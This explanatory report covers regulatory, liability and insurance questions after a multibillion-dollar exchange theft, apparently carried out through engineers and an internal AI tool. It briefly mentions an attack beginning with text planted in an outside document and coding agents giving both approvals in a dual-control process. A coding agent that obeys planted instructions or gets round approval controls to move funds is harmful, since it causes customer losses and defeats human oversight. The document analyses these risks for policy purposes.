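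By December the Abu Dhabi FSRA was reviewing Binance's controls. EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026) quotes a senior official, Wai Lum Kwok, saying the review will assess how Binance approves and supervises outside vendors. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi regulator reviews Binance governance and wallets* (2026) reports that the review also covers governance and the ratio of hot to cold wallets.

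The wallet ratio is an obvious subject, since the thieves took billions from hot wallets. The interest in vendors is more surprising, because Binance says the attackers went through its own engineers and an internal AI tool, and no supplier is known to have failed. But an internal tool may well run on another company's model, which a vendor review would cover. The FSRA can also demand information that Binance has not published, such as what the tool had permission to do.

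After the Binance hack, US regulators asked about banks' systems for detecting anomalous behavior, according to iTnews' *Binance hack prompted US regulators to check in on bank systems*.

### Do rules written for people cover agents?

There is a good argument that existing rules are enough, since most of them apply to accounts, changes and systems regardless of who or what is behind them. DORA covers every change to a firm's systems, including those an agent writes. New York's definition of a privileged account includes service accounts, which programs use, and PCI DSS applies least privilege to them too. Deloitte Tohmatsu compared recent thefts with existing guidelines and found that the guidelines already address the main weaknesses, though firms need to work out the details for their own systems.

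Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, makes a related point about investment. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes him asking why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". On this view, a firm only has to apply its existing limits on staff to agents. A separate rulebook for AI could become outdated quickly or lead firms to treat agents as another department's responsibility.

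The opposing view is that some rules on logins and identity, the areas where agents cause trouble, are written for people. New York requires a second login factor for "any individual" who uses a firm's systems. DORA's standards require a unique identity for each member of staff. Neither clearly requires a firm to give an agent its own identity, so a firm that runs an agent under a developer's login may comply with the wording and still leave investigators unable to tell whether the developer or the agent acted.

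PCI DSS has a similar weakness. When a firm uses manual code review, the reviewer must be someone other than the code's author. If an agent wrote the code, the engineer who directed it could claim to be an independent reviewer, although one person would then control both steps. A firm could also argue that the engineer is the author and another of the engineer's agents is the reviewer.

Another gap is that a firm has to test and approve changes to its own systems, but a vendor may replace the model behind an agent without the firm changing anything. DORA's supplier rules cover this only indirectly. The firm could use its contract to require notice of new model versions, and test each one before using it on wallet software.

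The existing rules cover more than their critics suggest. Enforced strictly, they would already prohibit giving an agent permanent rights to deploy wallet software when its task doesn't require them. The gaps in identity and authorship are narrow, but a regulator should close them because they weaken the controls between one engineer and the signing service. It could do so without a new law, by stating that an agent needs its own recorded identity and that the person who directs an agent counts as the author of its code.

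### Customers and exchanges

In practice, customers bear the loss when an exchange cannot or will not pay. WazirX's customers waited more than a year. Under a restructuring that a Singapore court approved in October 2025, they got part of their balances back in coins, and claims on future recoveries and profits for much of the rest. Binance (2026), by contrast, promised within days to absorb the loss itself. It is now pursuing the thieves with a freezing order that Nagraj (2026), in *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’*, describes as one of the largest of its kind.

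MiCA gives customers in the EU a stronger position. A custodian is liable for coins lost in an incident attributable to it, up to their market value at the time of the loss. To avoid liability, it must show that the incident happened independently of its services and operations, as a fault in the blockchain itself might. A custodian's coding agent is clearly part of its operations, so it would be hard to avoid liability by blaming the agent. But because the cap is fixed at the time of the loss, a customer whose coins double in price before the custodian pays can buy back only half of them.

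A right to compensation is also limited by what the custodian can pay. MiCA requires a firm that runs a trading platform to hold capital of at least €150,000 or a quarter of its yearly fixed overheads, whichever is higher. A firm with fixed overheads of €40 million a year would need €10 million, a small fraction of the amount stolen in any of the largest thefts.

Exchanges and payment firms are customers of banks. Under US commercial law, a business generally bears the loss from a false payment order if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. In 2010, thieves used malware to steal the login of Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company, and sent $440,000 from its account to Cyprus. The company had declined its bank's offer of dual control, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that it had to bear the loss. A firm that accepted dual control but let one engineer's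 agents give both approvals would probably have to bear the loss too.

### Whether an agent can take the blame

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The case was small and doesn't bind other courts, but a court seems unlikely to be more sympathetic to a custodian that made the same argument about a coding agent.

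These questions become harder when programs deal with each other, as a Singapore case shows. In April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update one of its programs. The error distorted prices on the exchange, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades in its own books the next day, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so.

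The court had to decide whether B2C2 had known the trades were a mistake. Since its program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, the judges looked at what the programmer had known and believed. That approach fits coding agents poorly because no programmer decides in advance what an agent will do with a particular task, and the engineer who assigns the task may not know either. Courts will probably find it easier to ask whether the firm gave the agent reasonable limits, which is another reason to record who set them.

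### Suppliers, model developers and insurers

A firm that has reimbursed its customers will struggle to recover much from its suppliers. Bybit used Safe's wallet software for free, and open-source licenses normally exclude liability. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A custodian that spent $2 million a year on coding agents and lost $300 million through one could therefore claim less than 1% of its loss. A large customer may negotiate a higher limit, but a model developer is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for money it never handles.

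The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company can't use them to recover stolen funds.

Insurers may dispute whether a policy covers a theft. In December 2014, someone posing as an executive of BitPay, a bitcoin payment company, tricked the company into sending 5,000 bitcoin, worth about $1.8 million. BitPay's insurer refused to pay because the attacker had broken into a business partner's computer, not BitPay's, and BitPay sued. Bybit's loss also began on a supplier's computer, and an insurer could make the same argument about a loss that starts with text planted in an outside document.

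Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which don't usually cover theft. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A theft from an exchange would rarely be that severe, even if North Korea was behind it, but some policies may exclude more than Lloyd's requires.

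Insurers also face the problem that a few large thefts account for most of the losses. According to TRM Labs figures reproduced by Deloitte Tohmatsu, the median crypto theft in 2025 was $1.3 million, the average was $19.5 million, and ten thefts made up 81% of the total. An insurer can't easily spread losses like that across its customers, so it will probably keep coverage limits low or require strict controls. Before giving agents access to wallet software, a custodian can ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers a validly signed transfer caused by one of the custodian's own agents.
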